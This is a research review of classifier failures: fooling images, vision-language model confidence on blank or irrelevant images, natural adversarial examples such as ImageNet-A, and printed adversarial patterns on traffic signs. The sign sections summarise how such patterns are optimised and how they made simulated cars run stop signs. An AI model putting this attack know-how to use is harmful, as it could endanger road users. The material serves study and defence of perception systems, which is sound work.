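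Adversarial training makes these changes to the training pictures and penalises the network for the resulting errors. The network has to rely instead on features that only a large, visible change can create, such as stripes, so a search that raises its zebra score tends to draw stripes.

Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues used this effect to generate pictures in *Image Synthesis with a Single (Robust) Classifier* (2019). They started from random images with the typical colours and layout of a class, then raised a robust classifier's score for that class step by step, and obtained recognisable examples of it. With ordinary classifiers, the same procedure makes imperceptible, meaningless changes, according to *Enhancing Diffusion-Based Image Synthesis with Robust Classifier Guidance* (2022).

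If a high-scoring image looks like its class, it is not a fooling image, and a person checking it would understand the label. In 2019, this protection meant low accuracy, and the ImageNet classifier that Santurkar and colleagues used was only 45% accurate. Robust classifiers can also rely on the wrong features. One of theirs, for horses and zebras, used the background instead of the animals, so the method failed to turn one animal into the other.

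*Are Perceptually-Aligned Gradients a General Property of Robust Classifiers?* (2019) found that the effect extends beyond adversarial training to networks that use randomised smoothing, which averages a classifier's decisions over many noisy copies of a picture. However, class-like images don't prove that a network is robust. *Adversarially robust segmentation models learn perceptually-aligned gradients* (2022) cites experiments in which training against a weak attacker produced such images but little or no robustness, and describes the reason for the connection between the two as still unclear.

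In *A New Kind of Adversarial Example* (July 2026), Borji started with correctly classified photographs and searched for images that differed from them by at least a set distance but kept the original label. At the largest distance on CIFAR-10, an ordinary ResNet-18 gave every image its original label with about 100% confidence. In a small test, five volunteers recognised only 8% of these images and chose "cannot tell" for 83%, although they recognised 85% of the originals.

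The search also succeeded every time against an adversarially trained network that withstood conventional attacks on 45% of images. But the volunteers saw only images made on the ordinary network. The robust network's images may have been easier to recognise, as Santurkar and colleagues' work would predict, so this result does not yet refute the idea that robust training makes fooling images meaningful. It does show that a network can resist small changes to an image and still give it the same label after very large ones.

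Borji's images transferred poorly between networks. VGG-16, another ImageNet network, gave the same label to about 10% of the images made on ResNet-152, and to none of those at the largest distance.

### How a vision-language model's confidence is measured

A vision-language model outputs text, so it has no single class score. To measure its confidence, researchers mostly use either the probabilities of the words in its answer or a number they prompt it to generate.

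The model writes in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and at each step a softmax gives a probability to every token in its vocabulary. Ferdous (2026), in *Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So*, averages the probabilities of the $T$ tokens in the answer:

$$c = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} p(y_t \mid y_{<t}, x)$$

Here $y_t$ is the token at step $t$, $y_{<t}$ is the text before it, and $x$ is the picture and question together. If a model writes "school" with probability 0.60 and then "bus" with probability 0.98, the average is 0.79. The second probability is high mostly because "bus" is a likely word after "school", whatever the picture shows. Other wordings of the same answer, such as "a yellow bus", also take some of the probability. A classifier's softmax has neither problem, because each class has one output.

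To get a stated confidence, researchers ask the model a follow-up question. In *The Visual Insensitivity Gap*, Zhang (2026) shows the model its own answer and asks how confident it is on a scale from 0 to 100. The reply is also generated text, so it may not match the token probabilities. Some prompts ask for a separate number for each option, and these need not sum to 100, so a model can give 90 to two incompatible answers.

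A classifier's 95% confidence, a 95% from token probabilities and a 95 written in a model's answer are therefore different quantities. We can compare how well each separates right answers from wrong ones.

Ferdous made that comparison with 100 food photographs, each with four possible labels. A program blurred, darkened or otherwise degraded the photographs. The stated confidence of Qwen2-VL-2B, a small open model, averaged between 0.87 and 0.90 in all 19 conditions. With moderate darkening, the model got about eight answers wrong, and a randomly chosen right answer had a higher token probability than a randomly chosen wrong one 92% of the time. It had a higher stated confidence only 61% of the time, where chance is 50%. Token probability looks like the better signal of whether an answer is right, but the evidence is thin because the model made too few errors in most conditions for a firm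 estimate.

Another method is to ask the same question repeatedly and measure how much the answers vary. In *Visual Semantic Entropy*, Ta, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) found that this can also make a model seem certain when it should be in doubt. Given an ambiguous picture of a bag, a model answered "pouch" every time. It also answered "bag" and "pocket" only after they altered the picture slightly.

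### Dark, blank, unrelated and missing images

The most severe darkening in Ferdous's experiment left 15% of the original brightness and added noise, which made the images close to uninformative. Accuracy fell from 99% to 22%, about what guessing would give, but the stated confidence was still 0.87 and the average token probability fell by only 0.06. A threshold on either number would have accepted most of these answers.

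Nam, Fensore and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Cross-Signal Coherence in Mammography Vision-Language Models*, asked four open models to judge breast density and to assign a BI-RADS category, the standard code radiologists use to report a mammogram. They then replaced the mammogram with an unrelated photograph or a blank grey image, or supplied no image. Every question included the option "none of the above", which was the correct choice in all three cases.

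The table gives the share of questions on which each model chose that option, averaging the three cases without a valid mammogram.

| Model | BI-RADS, real mammogram | BI-RADS, no valid mammogram | Density, real mammogram | Density, no valid mammogram |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedGemma-4B | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 12.7% |
| Lingshu-7B | 0.0% | 20.6% | 0.0% | 20.9% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 62.8% | 91.7% | 33.2% | 81.5% |
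| InternVL3-8B | 13.7% | 91.0% | 0.0% | 75.3% |

MedGemma, which has medical training, assigned a BI-RADS category to every unrelated, blank or missing image, with a stated confidence of about 95 out of 100. The models' confidence in their chosen answer usually stayed near 90 to 100 whether or not they were given a mammogram. It was sometimes lower when they declined to choose a category. With no image, for example, InternVL3 answered "none of the above" with a confidence near zero.

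Much of Qwen2-VL's apparent success on junk images was blanket refusal, since it also declined to categorise most of the real mammograms. But on a second collection, where a question could come with several images, it chose "none of the above" for only 0.7% of real cases. InternVL3 came closest to the desired behaviour, since it usually answered when given a mammogram and declined otherwise.

These are small models doing a task they perform badly. On real mammograms, none of them beat the 59.4% accuracy of always choosing the most common BI-RADS category. Shuffling the options and adding a few fillers changed between 40% and 99% of answers. The results show that a model can state high confidence in an answer that has no visual basis, but the rates may not hold for stronger models or simpler questions.

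Leading models can also answer without a picture. Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) report in *MIRAGE* that frontier models confidently made up number plates, expiry dates and lists of people for images that did not exist. For every combination of model and benchmark they tested, accuracy without images was greater than the gain from adding them, as it would be for a model that scored 50% without images and 80% with them. However, a missing image is a software fault, and a model might respond differently to a blank frame from a camera.

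A clear picture can have little influence on an answer too. Zhang blurred the part of each picture that a question was about and measured the change in the probabilities for the next token:

$$\text{VSI} = \mathrm{KL}\big(f(\cdot \mid x, q)\,\|\,f(\cdot \mid x_\sigma, q)\big)$$

Here $f$ gives the token probabilities for picture $x$ and question $q$, and $x_\sigma$ is the blurred version of $x$. KL divergence is zero when the two sets of probabilities are identical. Across six models and three collections of questions, the divergence was below 0.05 for 40% to 97% of samples.

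That range overstates the number of failures because many of the answers were right. A model that correctly says there is no spoon in a picture should give the same answer after a blur. The serious cases are confident errors, and Zhang shows six questions that three models all answered wrongly with more than 99% confidence. Some of these answers denied that a plainly visible object was there, and blurring the relevant area barely changed the models' output. Zhang drew these examples from only 11 questions that met the selection criteria, so errors this extreme and this widely shared were rare.

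On 83 of the insensitive samples, a simple classifier that read the output of each model's vision component could tell blurred pictures from clear ones 72% to 79% of the time. Yet the model's most likely token changed in only 2% to 11% of cases. Blurring the whole picture had a much larger effect. For Qwen3-VL-8B, it reduced the share of samples with almost no change from 41.5% to 6.0%. The models use their visual input, but not always the part that the question concerns.

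### What has changed since 2014

Image classifiers have become more accurate on photographs without becoming generally resistant to fooling images. The networks in these searches are several years old (ViT-B/16 dates from 2020 and SigLIP from 2023), so the results do not measure how hard it would be to fool the strongest models of late 2026. They do show that the problem persisted in better architectures than AlexNet.

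Adversarial training is an improvement because searching for images that the classifier labels confidently then tends to produce ones a person can recognise, but it has reduced accuracy and its protection is incomplete. Vision-language models can also reply that a picture does not show what the question asks about, which the 2014 classifiers could not do. InternVL3 often gave that reply appropriately, but MedGemma almost never did, so anyone building a system would have to test their own model with blank and irrelevant frames before relying on it to decline.

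## How do errors on natural pictures differ?

Natural errors occur on ordinary photographs rather than on images made to deceive a classifier. For most of these photographs, the classifier should have given a different label, whereas it should give a fooling image no label. The two kinds of error share some causes, such as a heavy reliance on texture, but measures that reduce one often do little to reduce the other.

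### Collecting photographs that classifiers get wrong

Hendrycks and colleagues built two test sets of such photographs. The first, ImageNet-A, has 7,500 pictures of objects from 200 ImageNet classes. They chose the classes so that mistakes would be glaring, such as labelling a Persian cat a candle, and avoided near-identical pairs such as Norwich and Norfolk terriers.

The photographs came from sites such as iNaturalist and Flickr, where users label what they upload. Two versions of ResNet-50 classified ten crops of each photograph. A filter then discarded the photograph if either network got any crop right or gave the correct class more than 15% confidence. A second filter kept at most 15 examples of each confusion, so that one common mistake could not dominate. Finally, graduate students who had memorised the classes picked out clear pictures that each showed only one class.

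For dragonflies, the process started with 81,413 photographs. The first filter left the 8,925, about 11%, that both networks misclassified on every crop. The second left 1,452, and the students chose 80. Some of the 8,925 were unclear, but Hendrycks and colleagues estimated that hundreds more than the 80 would have qualified. The share of photographs that were both clear and badly misclassified was therefore between a fraction of 1% and 11%. Milder mistakes, where the network was right on some crops and wrong on others, would add to that.

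A new ResNet-50 that was not used in the filtering classified only 2.17% of ImageNet-A correctly. Ordinary classifiers usually get at least 90% right on standard photographs of the same classes, and the students got about 90% right on ImageNet-A itself. DenseNet-121, which has a different design, scored 2.16%, so the errors were not limited to ResNet-50.

ImageNet-A includes both confident and unconfident errors, because its filter limited confidence in the right class but set no minimum for the wrong one. *Rethinking Natural Adversarial Examples for Classification Models* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2021) shows three mistakes by a network named ResNeXt-50, which labelled a stingray a volcano with 87.8% confidence, a lynx a park bench with 72.8%, and a garter snake a stone wall with 32.2%. If people reviewed every prediction made with less than 80% confidence, only the stingray would escape review.

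The second test set, ImageNet-O, contains 2,000 pictures chosen to show things outside ImageNet's 1,000 classes, such as a *Tyrannosaurus rex*, for which the closest listed class is triceratops. Some of the pictures turned out to show a listed class. Hendrycks and colleagues kept only pictures that a ResNet-50 had labelled with high confidence. Any listed label is wrong for a picture of something outside the classes, so the correct output is the same as for a fooling image, even though a person can recognise what the picture shows.

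They then tested whether low confidence could separate these pictures from ordinary ones. Their measure, the area under the precision-recall curve, is 100% if a network is less confident about every unfamiliar picture than about any familiar one, and 16.67% if its confidence is unrelated to familiarity. ResNet-50 scored 16.20%, which is unsurprising because the filter had selected pictures that ResNet-50 was confident about. But DenseNet-121 scored 16.11%, and the best network they tried, the vision transformer DeiT-base, reached only 24.8%.

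### How newer models score

Accuracy on ImageNet-A has risen a lot. DeiT-base reached 28.2% after training on ImageNet alone. Li and colleagues report that by 2020 a much larger network, trained with a vast amount of extra data, had reached 83.7%. Meta's model in *Perception Encoder* (2025), which matches pictures to captions as CLIP does, averaged 86.6% over six tests that include ImageNet-A and the standard ImageNet validation set. *Beyond Standard Benchmarks* (Jia, MaungMaung and colleagues, 2026) compared 22 vision-language models on ImageNet-A and other difficult pictures, and the SigLIP2 family did best overall.

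These scores overstate how far natural errors have declined. *LAION-C* (2025) notes that older test sets of this kind have become less challenging for models trained on web-scale data. One possible reason is that this data includes the test pictures or very similar ones, a risk that Li and colleagues also raise. ImageNet-A also consists of pictures that ResNet-50 got wrong. A newer model with a high score avoids those mistakes but will make others, and repeating the filtering with that model would produce a new collection on which it scored close to zero.

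Adversarial training, which tends to make high-scoring images recognisable, does not help here. In Hendrycks and colleagues' tests, it lowered ResNet-50's accuracy on ImageNet-A from 2.17% to 1.68%. In Jia and colleagues' tests of newer models, adversarially trained versions of CLIP averaged 34.17%, lower than ordinary CLIP.

### What causes natural errors

Hendrycks and colleagues looked through tens of thousands of candidate pictures and noticed recurring mistakes. Networks associated snow with shovels, wood with nails, and hummingbird feeders with hummingbirds. These associations are a natural result of training that attaches one label to a whole picture, background included. The networks also applied some classes too broadly, for example by labelling thin radiating lines as a harvestman, a long-legged arachnid.

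To test the role of the background, Li and colleagues first made heat maps of the areas that most influenced ResNeXt-50's answers on 100 randomly chosen ImageNet-A pictures. In about 70% of its mistakes, the area that most influenced the wrong answer did not overlap the object. For the lynx, that area was a wooden bridge under the animal.

They then had ten volunteers crop each picture to its object. The volunteers removed 127 pictures that showed several classes or did not seem to contain the labelled object, including an "ambulance" photograph without an ambulance. Cropping raised the accuracy of a standard ResNet-50 from 0% to 25.2%. Some of that gain could be an artefact, because the filter had chosen pictures that ResNet-50 got wrong, and almost any change might correct a few of its answers. But networks that were not used in the filtering also improved. ResNeXt-101 rose from 5.9% to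 34.8%, and EfficientNet-B7, a stronger network, from 38.1% to 49.3%.

Cropping removes the background, but it also enlarges the object because the program resizes the cropped picture to fit the network. To separate these effects, Li and colleagues repeated the test with objects kept close to their original size, and ResNet-50 scored 16.9%. About two-thirds of its improvement therefore came from removing the background and the rest from enlarging the object.

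An object detector can do some of this cropping automatically. Li and colleagues used one to find regions likely to contain an object and passed each region to a classifier, which raised EfficientNet-B7's accuracy from 38.1% to 45.7%. A camera system with a detector may therefore make fewer background errors than a classifier tested on whole photographs.

Many errors remained after cropping. Li and colleagues collected 3,286 pictures that ResNet-50 still got wrong when the object filled a normal share of the frame. Their best network got 49.6% of these right. Two people who had studied the classes got 79.5% and 76.7% right on a sample of 600. Unusual poses, lighting and partly hidden objects probably explain much of the gap. Both people got the same 47 pictures wrong, about 8% of the sample, so a few of these pictures are hard for people too.

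Hoak, Sheatsley and McDaniel (2024), in *Err on the Side of Texture*, attribute errors on natural pictures mainly to texture. They ran ResNet-50 on 362,880 synthetic pictures of textures such as stripes, grids and fluff, with no objects in them. The model labelled more than 25,000 of them, about 7%, with confidence at or close to 100%. Many of the labels made sense, such as "window screen" for grids and "waffle iron" for waffled surfaces.

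Nobody had optimised these textures to fool the network, so they fall between natural pictures and fooling images. They resemble the repetitive patterns that evolutionary searches produced, and suggest that a patterned surface filling a camera's view could receive a confident label by accident.

Hoak and colleagues also tried to identify the texture in ordinary photographs. Let $T_i$ be a list of how strongly the network associates texture $i$ with each of the 1,000 classes, and let $p(x)$ be its softmax output for photograph $x$. Their method chooses the texture whose list is most similar to the output:

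$$\text{texture}(x) = \arg\max_i \frac{p(x) \cdot T_i}{\|p(x)\|\,\|T_i\|}$$

By this measure, more than 90% of ImageNet-A pictures had a different texture from the one most common in their true class. Hoak and colleagues conclude that mismatched textures explain errors on natural pictures.

The 90% figure is weaker evidence than it looks, because the method infers the texture from the network's own output. If the network labels a fly "honeycomb", its output will resemble its output for honeycomb-like textures, whatever the photograph looks like, so almost any badly misclassified picture will appear to have the wrong texture. Ten graduate students checked the method by eye and agreed with it 61% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing, but they checked ordinary ImageNet photographs, not ImageNet-A. The cropping experiment is better evidence about causes, because it changed the pictures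 and measured the effect on the labels.

### Comparing the three kinds of input

| | Fooling image | Uninformative frame | Natural error |
|---|---|---|---|
| How often does it arise unprompted? | Almost never, since someone has to search for it | Whenever glare, dirt, darkness or a fault hides the scene | Regularly, in ordinary use |
| What causes the error? | A search finds a pattern that drives up one class's score | The classifier must pick a class without evidence for any | Misleading backgrounds or textures, small objects, unusual views |
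| Would an observer notice? | They would see an odd pattern, but probably not guess the label | Yes, if they saw the frame | Only if they saw the label, because the picture looks normal |
| Is the label stable from frame to frame? | Only if the pattern still works as angle and light change | Possibly, if the obstruction stays in place | Often not |
| Does more data help? | Against the kinds of image included in training, but new searches often succeed | Against the kinds of damage included in training | Yes, substantially |
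| What is the correct output? | No label | No label, and a warning that the camera cannot see | Usually a different label |

Uninformative frames arise by accident, as natural errors do, but like fooling images they contain nothing for the classifier to label. The boundary between uninformative frames and natural errors is gradual. As fog thickens around a dog, "dog" remains the right answer until nobody could make out the animal. After that, the right answer is that fog is blocking the camera's view.

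Experiments on degraded photographs test classifiers on pictures just short of that point. Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, trained an ImageNet network on pictures with random noise. Its accuracy on noisy photographs rose from 40.3% to 67.5%, but it fell from 60.0% to 54.0% in simulated fog and from 45.2% to 39.0% at reduced contrast. Training on one kind of damage can thus make a classifier worse at another, so its accuracy on noisy pictures is a poor guide to how it will cope with mist on the lens.

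More training data has worked better against natural errors, although the type of data matters. Hendrycks and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on about 14 million labelled photographs, ten times the usual number, and its accuracy on ImageNet-A rose from 2.17% to 11.41%. Training on four-fifths of ImageNet-A itself produced no clear improvement on the remaining fifth. Changes in design sometimes helped more than extra data did. Res2Net-50, a modified ResNet-50, scored 14.59% without extra photographs.

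There is little evidence on how stable errors on natural pictures are from frame to frame. Hendrycks and colleagues report that the label for a swimming alligator jumped between unrelated classes across successive frames. If most natural errors change like this, a system that compares several frames could discard many of them. This check would help less with a dirty lens or a printed pattern that looks much the same in every frame, because the wrong label might also stay the same.

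The last row of the table matters most for design. A system loses nothing by rejecting a fooling image, because there was no object to recognise. If it rejects the alligator picture, it avoids calling the animal a cliff but still does not know that an alligator is there. Similarly, when it rejects an uninformative frame, it does not know whether anything is in front of the camera, so it has to wait for a better frame or use another sensor.

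### Are they all the same problem underneath?

One might object that these differences are shallow and that every such error reflects the same imperfect learning. Ford and colleagues argue this more precisely for adversarial examples made with small perturbations, which they connect to ordinary mistakes on noisy pictures.

Take a correctly classified picture $x_0$ and add random noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to every value in it. Suppose the boundary between the right label and the wrong ones is flat and lies at distance $d$ from $x_0$. Only the part of the noise that points straight at the boundary can carry the picture across, and that part follows a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$. If $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution, the share of noisy copies that the classifier gets wrong is

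$$\mu = \Phi\left(-\frac{d}{\sigma}\right), \qquad \text{so} \qquad d = -\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\mu)$$

For example, suppose noise with $\sigma = 0.1$ causes errors 1% of the time. Since $\Phi^{-1}(0.01)$ is about −2.33, the nearest error is about 0.23 from the original picture. A CIFAR-10 picture has $n = 3{,}072$ values, so a typical noisy copy is $\sigma\sqrt{n}$, or about 5.54, from the original. A 1% error rate on visibly noisy pictures therefore implies an error more than 20 times closer, where the change may be too small to notice.

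Real boundaries are not flat, so Ford and colleagues searched for the nearest errors of several CIFAR-10 and ImageNet networks. For most pictures, the distances were close to the formula's prediction. They also used the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, which holds for a boundary of any shape. It implies that if a classifier gets a share $\mu < 1/2$ of the noisy copies wrong, at least half of the noisy copies are within $-\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\mu)$ of an error. Any classifier will therefore have errors close to typical noisy pictures unless it makes almost no mistakes on noisy pictures.

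This is good evidence that small-perturbation examples and ordinary mistakes under noise are closely related. It does not carry over directly to fooling images, because the argument depends on each image having a correct label. Ford and colleagues start with a photograph, assume that its noisy copies keep the same correct label, and count any other label as an error. A picture of static has no correct label among the classes, so every label is an error, $\mu$ is 100%, and the distance to the nearest error is zero, which is uninformative. The argument also concerns only whether a picture crosses a boundary, not how confident the classifier is on the other side.

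One could adapt the theorem by replacing errors with pictures that receive at least 99% confidence, and by starting from plain grey instead of a photograph. If one in 1,000 samples of static reached that confidence, at least half of all samples would lie within $3.09\,\sigma$ of a picture that did. But this version would connect fooling images to the classifier's behaviour on static, not to its mistakes on photographs. It would also give no bound for a classifier that never reached 99% on static.

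The effects of adversarial training are also evidence against a single cause. If all these errors had one cause, a remedy for one kind should help with the others. Ford and colleagues found that adversarial training improved accuracy on blurred and noisy pictures, as their argument predicts, but cut a CIFAR-10 network's accuracy from about 85% to 55% on the most severe reduction in contrast. Adversarial training also failed to help on ImageNet-A.

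### What people see in fooling images

Human judgements can also help test how different the errors are. If people can see why a network chose its label for a fooling image, the network may be using real features of the object, as it does when it mistakes a background for a class. Zhou and Firestone compare this to seeing that a cloud looks like a dog without thinking it is one. A classifier can't make that distinction because it has to choose whichever label fits best. On this view, a fooling image labelled "bagel" looks more like a bagel than like most other things.

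Their first test, which had people choose between the network's label and a random one, is weak support for that view, because a rough match in colour might be enough. They therefore ran a harder version, in which people chose between the network's first and second choices, such as "bagel" and "pretzel" for a round golden shape. People picked the network's first choice about 62% of the time, against 50% for guessing, as calculated from the data by Dujmović and colleagues. In another version, people chose which of eight pictures of static best matched a label, and agreed with the network 29% of the time, against 12.5% for guessing.

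When Dujmović and colleagues offered people competing labels, agreement with the network fell almost to chance. They also varied the images, because the 2014 searches had produced several fooling images for each label. One group of people chose the images that looked most and least like their label, and other people then matched each of these to one of four labels. Agreement was well above chance for the best images and below chance for the worst, although the network was more than 99% confident about both. People may therefore find a label apt for one fooling image and absurd for another of the same class.

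They also made new static images that AlexNet or ResNet-18 labelled confidently, and showed them to people three at a time. People matched the images to labels no better than by guessing, and agreement was not significantly above chance for any single image. The earlier success with static involved only eight images, so it may not hold for static in general.

Zhou and Firestone's explanation fits many of the striped and gridded images, which exaggerate the same cues that mislead classifiers on real photographs, but not the new static images, where people could find nothing that resembled the label.

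In a final experiment, Dujmović and colleagues chose 20 images that had fooled at least nine out of ten networks. When people chose among competing labels for these images, they agreed with the networks slightly less often than expected by chance. Agreement should have increased if the networks had been responding to features that people also use. The natural pictures in ImageNet-A also fool many networks at once, but people recognise about 90% of them. A human reviewer could therefore correct most errors on natural pictures, but could at best reject most fooling images.

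## Can a fooling image work through a real camera?

Printed patterns can make a car's camera system report a traffic sign that is not there, and by 2025 researchers had shown this on two commercial models. They optimised the patterns to work despite changes in distance, angle and light, and many of them look like logos or graffiti. The researchers did not test the striped and static-like images from 2014 in the same way, so the evidence about fooling images in the strict sense is mostly indirect.

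Sitawarin, Bhagoji and colleagues (2018), in *DARTS*, built a small system that shows the main steps in reading traffic signs. A camera behind the windscreen records video. A detector looks for circles, because many traffic signs are round, and cuts each one out of the frame. The system resizes the cut-out to 32 × 32 pixels and passes it to a classifier trained on 43 types of German traffic sign. If the highest softmax output is above a threshold, the system reports that sign. Otherwise it treats the circle as a false alarm. A complete vehicle would also compare reports over several frames, perhaps check them against a map or other sensors, and then decide whether to act.

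### From the printer to the pixels

Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2018) point out in *Physical Adversarial Examples for Object Detectors* that a printer cannot produce every colour a screen can, and may shift those it does. In poor light, from far away or at a sharp angle, their camera picked up only a sign's shape, general colour and lettering, and their patterns stopped working.

Lu, Sibai and Fabry (2017), in *Adversarial Examples that Fool Detectors*, measured how much less effective a pattern becomes when it is printed and filmed. They designed three patterns to hide a stop sign from the detector Faster R-CNN. When they added the patterns to video digitally, the detector found the sign in no more than about 9% of frames. When they stuck printed versions on a real sign and filmed it from a passing car, the detector found the sign in 65%, 43% and 37% of frames. For ordinary stop signs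 nearby, which were smaller, the figures were 58%, 48% and 74%. Only the third pattern, by far the most garish, clearly reduced detection.

*The Outline of Deception* (2025), a study of attacks on traffic signs, also states that physical patterns typically need much larger changes than digital ones. This is a serious problem for adversarial examples that rely on small perturbations, but a fooling image can use bold colours and large shapes from the start. The striped and gridded images of 2014 would probably survive printing better than the ones that look like static, where the detail changes from pixel to pixel.

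Distance removes fine detail too. If an object of width $L$ is at distance $D$ from a camera with focal length $f$, measured in pixels, its width in the picture is

$$s = \frac{fL}{D}$$

In an image from a camera with a focal length of 1,000 pixels, a sign 75 cm wide is 30 pixels wide at 25 metres and 150 pixels wide at 5 metres. At 25 metres each pixel covers 2.5 cm of the sign, so finer detail blends together. Moving closer doesn't help if the classifier accepts only 32 × 32 pixels, because resizing the image merges the extra detail again.

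Lu and colleagues also tested the effect of lost detail directly, by halving the resolution of altered pictures and enlarging them again. For patterns designed for a single picture, the detector went from finding none of ten signs to finding all ten. The same treatment barely affected patterns designed to work across many views. They hypothesised that faint patterns work by adding up many tiny numerical effects, which any disturbance can upset, while bold ones contain shapes that the network recognises.

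### The dispute over moving cameras

In July 2017 the same group had argued in *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection* (Lu, Sibai and colleagues, 2017) that a moving camera makes such attacks largely harmless. They printed altered stop signs on A4 paper and photographed them. At half a metre, YOLO, a fast object detector, found 29% of the signs altered by one method and 65% of the unaltered ones. At a metre and a half, it found 27% of the altered signs and 28% of the unaltered ones, so the alteration made almost no difference.

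They also attached larger prints to a real stop sign and drove towards it. The prints rarely fooled the detector. In one case it labelled the sign a sports ball for two frames, and they attributed this mostly to low resolution and the detector's ordinary error rate. They argued that since the pattern worked only from certain positions, a car could still detect the sign by taking a majority vote over recent frames.

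The experiment was less decisive than the title suggests. The detector missed 72% of unaltered signs at 1.5 metres, so there were few detections for the pattern to prevent. One pattern, made to fool a classifier instead of a detector, even became more effective with distance. Lu and colleagues also used methods that optimised each pattern for one view, and they ended by asking whether anyone could make a pattern that worked from most viewpoints.

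Researchers soon showed that fooling patterns could work through a real camera. The usual approach, expectation over transformation, scores a candidate pattern by its average effect over many simulated views. Eykholt and colleagues used a version of it to make a poster and a pair of stickers for a stop sign, then filmed the sign outdoors from up to 30 feet (about 9 metres) away. A newer version of YOLO missed the sign in 72.5% of frames with the poster and 63.5% with the stickers. The team had not designed the patterns for Faster R-CNN, which missed the sign in 40.2% and 18.9% of frames, respectively. A majority vote over those frames would therefore have missed the sign with YOLO but detected it with Faster R-CNN.

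By December 2017 the sceptics had themselves fooled a detector with a printed sign. But every pattern they got to work required large, visible changes, so they still thought that having to find an object's outline gave detectors some natural protection.

### Getting past the detector

The aim in all those experiments was to hide a real sign. A fooling image instead has to make the system report an object where there is none, so it must fool the detector as well as the classifier.

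The 2014 classifiers had no output for "none of these", but a detector has something close to one. The version of YOLO that Eykholt and colleagues attacked divides a picture into 19 × 19 cells and considers five boxes in each, or 1,805 in total. For every box it estimates the probability that the box contains any object at all, and the probability of each class if it does. In their set-up, the program kept a box only if

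$$P(\text{object}) \times P(\text{class}) \geq 0.1$$

Suppose a detector gives a patch of static 99% for "stop sign" but only 5% for containing an object. The product is just under 0.05, so the program discards the box. If glare whites out the picture, the same check probably makes the detector more likely to report nothing than to name an object. The danger is then that the car misses something real.

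Eykholt and colleagues also tried a "creation attack", using stickers designed to raise both numbers. They put several copies on a cupboard and an office wall and filmed them from within 10 feet. The detector found stop signs in 25% to 79% of frames, depending on the video. The stickers' success depended on their size, their surroundings and the movement of the camera. The group called the results preliminary, but they show that a detector's extra check can fail. The group left other attacks for others to try, including objects that look like nonsense to a person but that a detector labels. They cited the 2014 images as evidence that this works digitally.

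### Why ordinary non-signs seldom cause trouble

Streets contain many round objects that are not traffic signs, and the classifier in *DARTS* would assign each of them one of its 43 labels. Sitawarin and colleagues argue that this normally does little harm because the confidence is usually low, so a threshold removes the label. They add that the label tends to change as the car moves, so the system can ignore objects it labels inconsistently.

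To test this, they made 100 copies of each of several pictures, varying the perspective, brightness and size at random. Real traffic signs kept the correct label with confidence close to 100%. Unaltered company logos received a mixture of labels with low average confidence, as the argument predicts. The labels for plain coloured discs also varied, depending on the disc's orientation and brightness, but the classifier was highly confident about them, contrary to the prediction.

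The plain discs matter because nobody had optimised them. They are a physical example of high confidence in an almost empty picture, and a confidence threshold would not have removed them. The defence then depends on the label changing between frames. Random copies are an imperfect test of that, because successive views from a car are much more alike. At 50 km/h and 30 frames per second, the car moves less than half a metre between frames. A disc could keep the same wrong label for several frames in a row, so a consistency check would have to cover a good part of the car's approach.

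Sitawarin and colleagues then optimised three kinds of sign so that a classifier would keep giving each one a chosen label as the view changed. The first kind were altered traffic signs, and the second were familiar logos, changed as little as possible. For the third, "custom signs", they started with a plain disc and used the program to set the colours within a shape such as a heart, a star or the words "Hello, World!".

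They printed two signs of each kind, 30 inches across, and mounted them on a pole. A car approached at about 16 km/h from 25 metres away, and the system examined every fifth frame. Counting only frames in which the detector found the sign, the table gives the share in which the classifier chose the intended label. The last column shows the results of a second classifier on the same videos, but only for the best sign of each kind.

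| Printed sign | Classifier it was designed for | Second classifier, best sign only |
|---|---|---|
| Altered traffic sign | 92.8% | 96.7% |
| Logo | 52.5% | 32.7% |
| Custom sign | 96.5% | 97.7% |

These figures come from six signs that had already done well in simulation, so they show what a determined person could achieve, not how often such a design works. The selection matters most in the last column, because only 3.3% of custom signs and 14.3% of logos received the intended label when Sitawarin and colleagues tested all their designs digitally on the second classifier. The slow approach also gave the system about 34 views of each sign, whereas at 50 km/h it would have had about 11.

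The logos and custom signs are not quite fooling images, because a passer-by would recognise the logo or see a coloured heart on a disc. They resemble fooling images, though, because no person would see a traffic sign in them and the correct output is no label. The custom signs resemble them more than the logos do, since the colours that sway the classifier mean nothing to a viewer. However, the detector in *DARTS* was easy to pass because it looked only for circles, and any round logo is a circle.

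In digital tests, adversarial training reduced the success rate of altered traffic signs from 54.3% to 2.5%, and that of logos from 85.7% to 11.4%. The training used altered pictures of traffic signs, which may be why logos still had the higher success rate afterwards.

*DARTS* also describes a sign that deceives without a classifier error. The sign is a lenticular print, a ribbed plastic sheet that shows different pictures from different angles, so a driver and a camera at different heights can see different signs. The classifier correctly identified whichever picture faced the camera, and a better classifier would have done the same.

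### From a wrong label to a wrong manoeuvre

A high error rate across video frames does not necessarily change what a car does. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023) tested this for patterns that hide stop signs from detectors, in *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?* They printed signs from earlier studies, filmed them from 4 to 45 metres away, and recorded how often each detector found them. They then used these rates in a simulation of a car with tracking, planning and control software.

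The most effective pattern hid the sign in 71.2% of frames on average, but none of the patterns made the simulated car run a stop sign at 25, 30 or 35 mph, because they didn't hide the sign reliably at the distances where the car had to start braking. At 30 mph, the car needed about 15 metres to brake. One pattern hid the sign well from far away, but between 15 and 20 metres the detector still found it in 90.4% of frames, early enough for the car to stop.

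Tracking also protected the car. With settings from Baidu's Apollo driving software, a tracker starts to follow an object once the detector has found it in four successive frames, and drops it only after six successive misses. It therefore keeps following an object through a few missed frames.

The simulation may have understated the risk because it dropped detections at random, frame by frame, which made long runs of misses rare. A real pattern is likely to either fool the detector or fail to for a whole stretch of road at a time. If it fooled the detector for a long stretch, the tracker could lose the sign.

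Wang and colleagues then redesigned the patterns to focus on the distances at which missing a sign would matter. The share of simulated runs in which the car passed the stop line rose from zero to around 70% on average. Even without a redesign, patterns printed on a pedestrian's T-shirt led to collisions in about 47% of runs. The 2023 study is good evidence against judging an attack by how many frames it fools, but it does not show that physical attacks are harmless.

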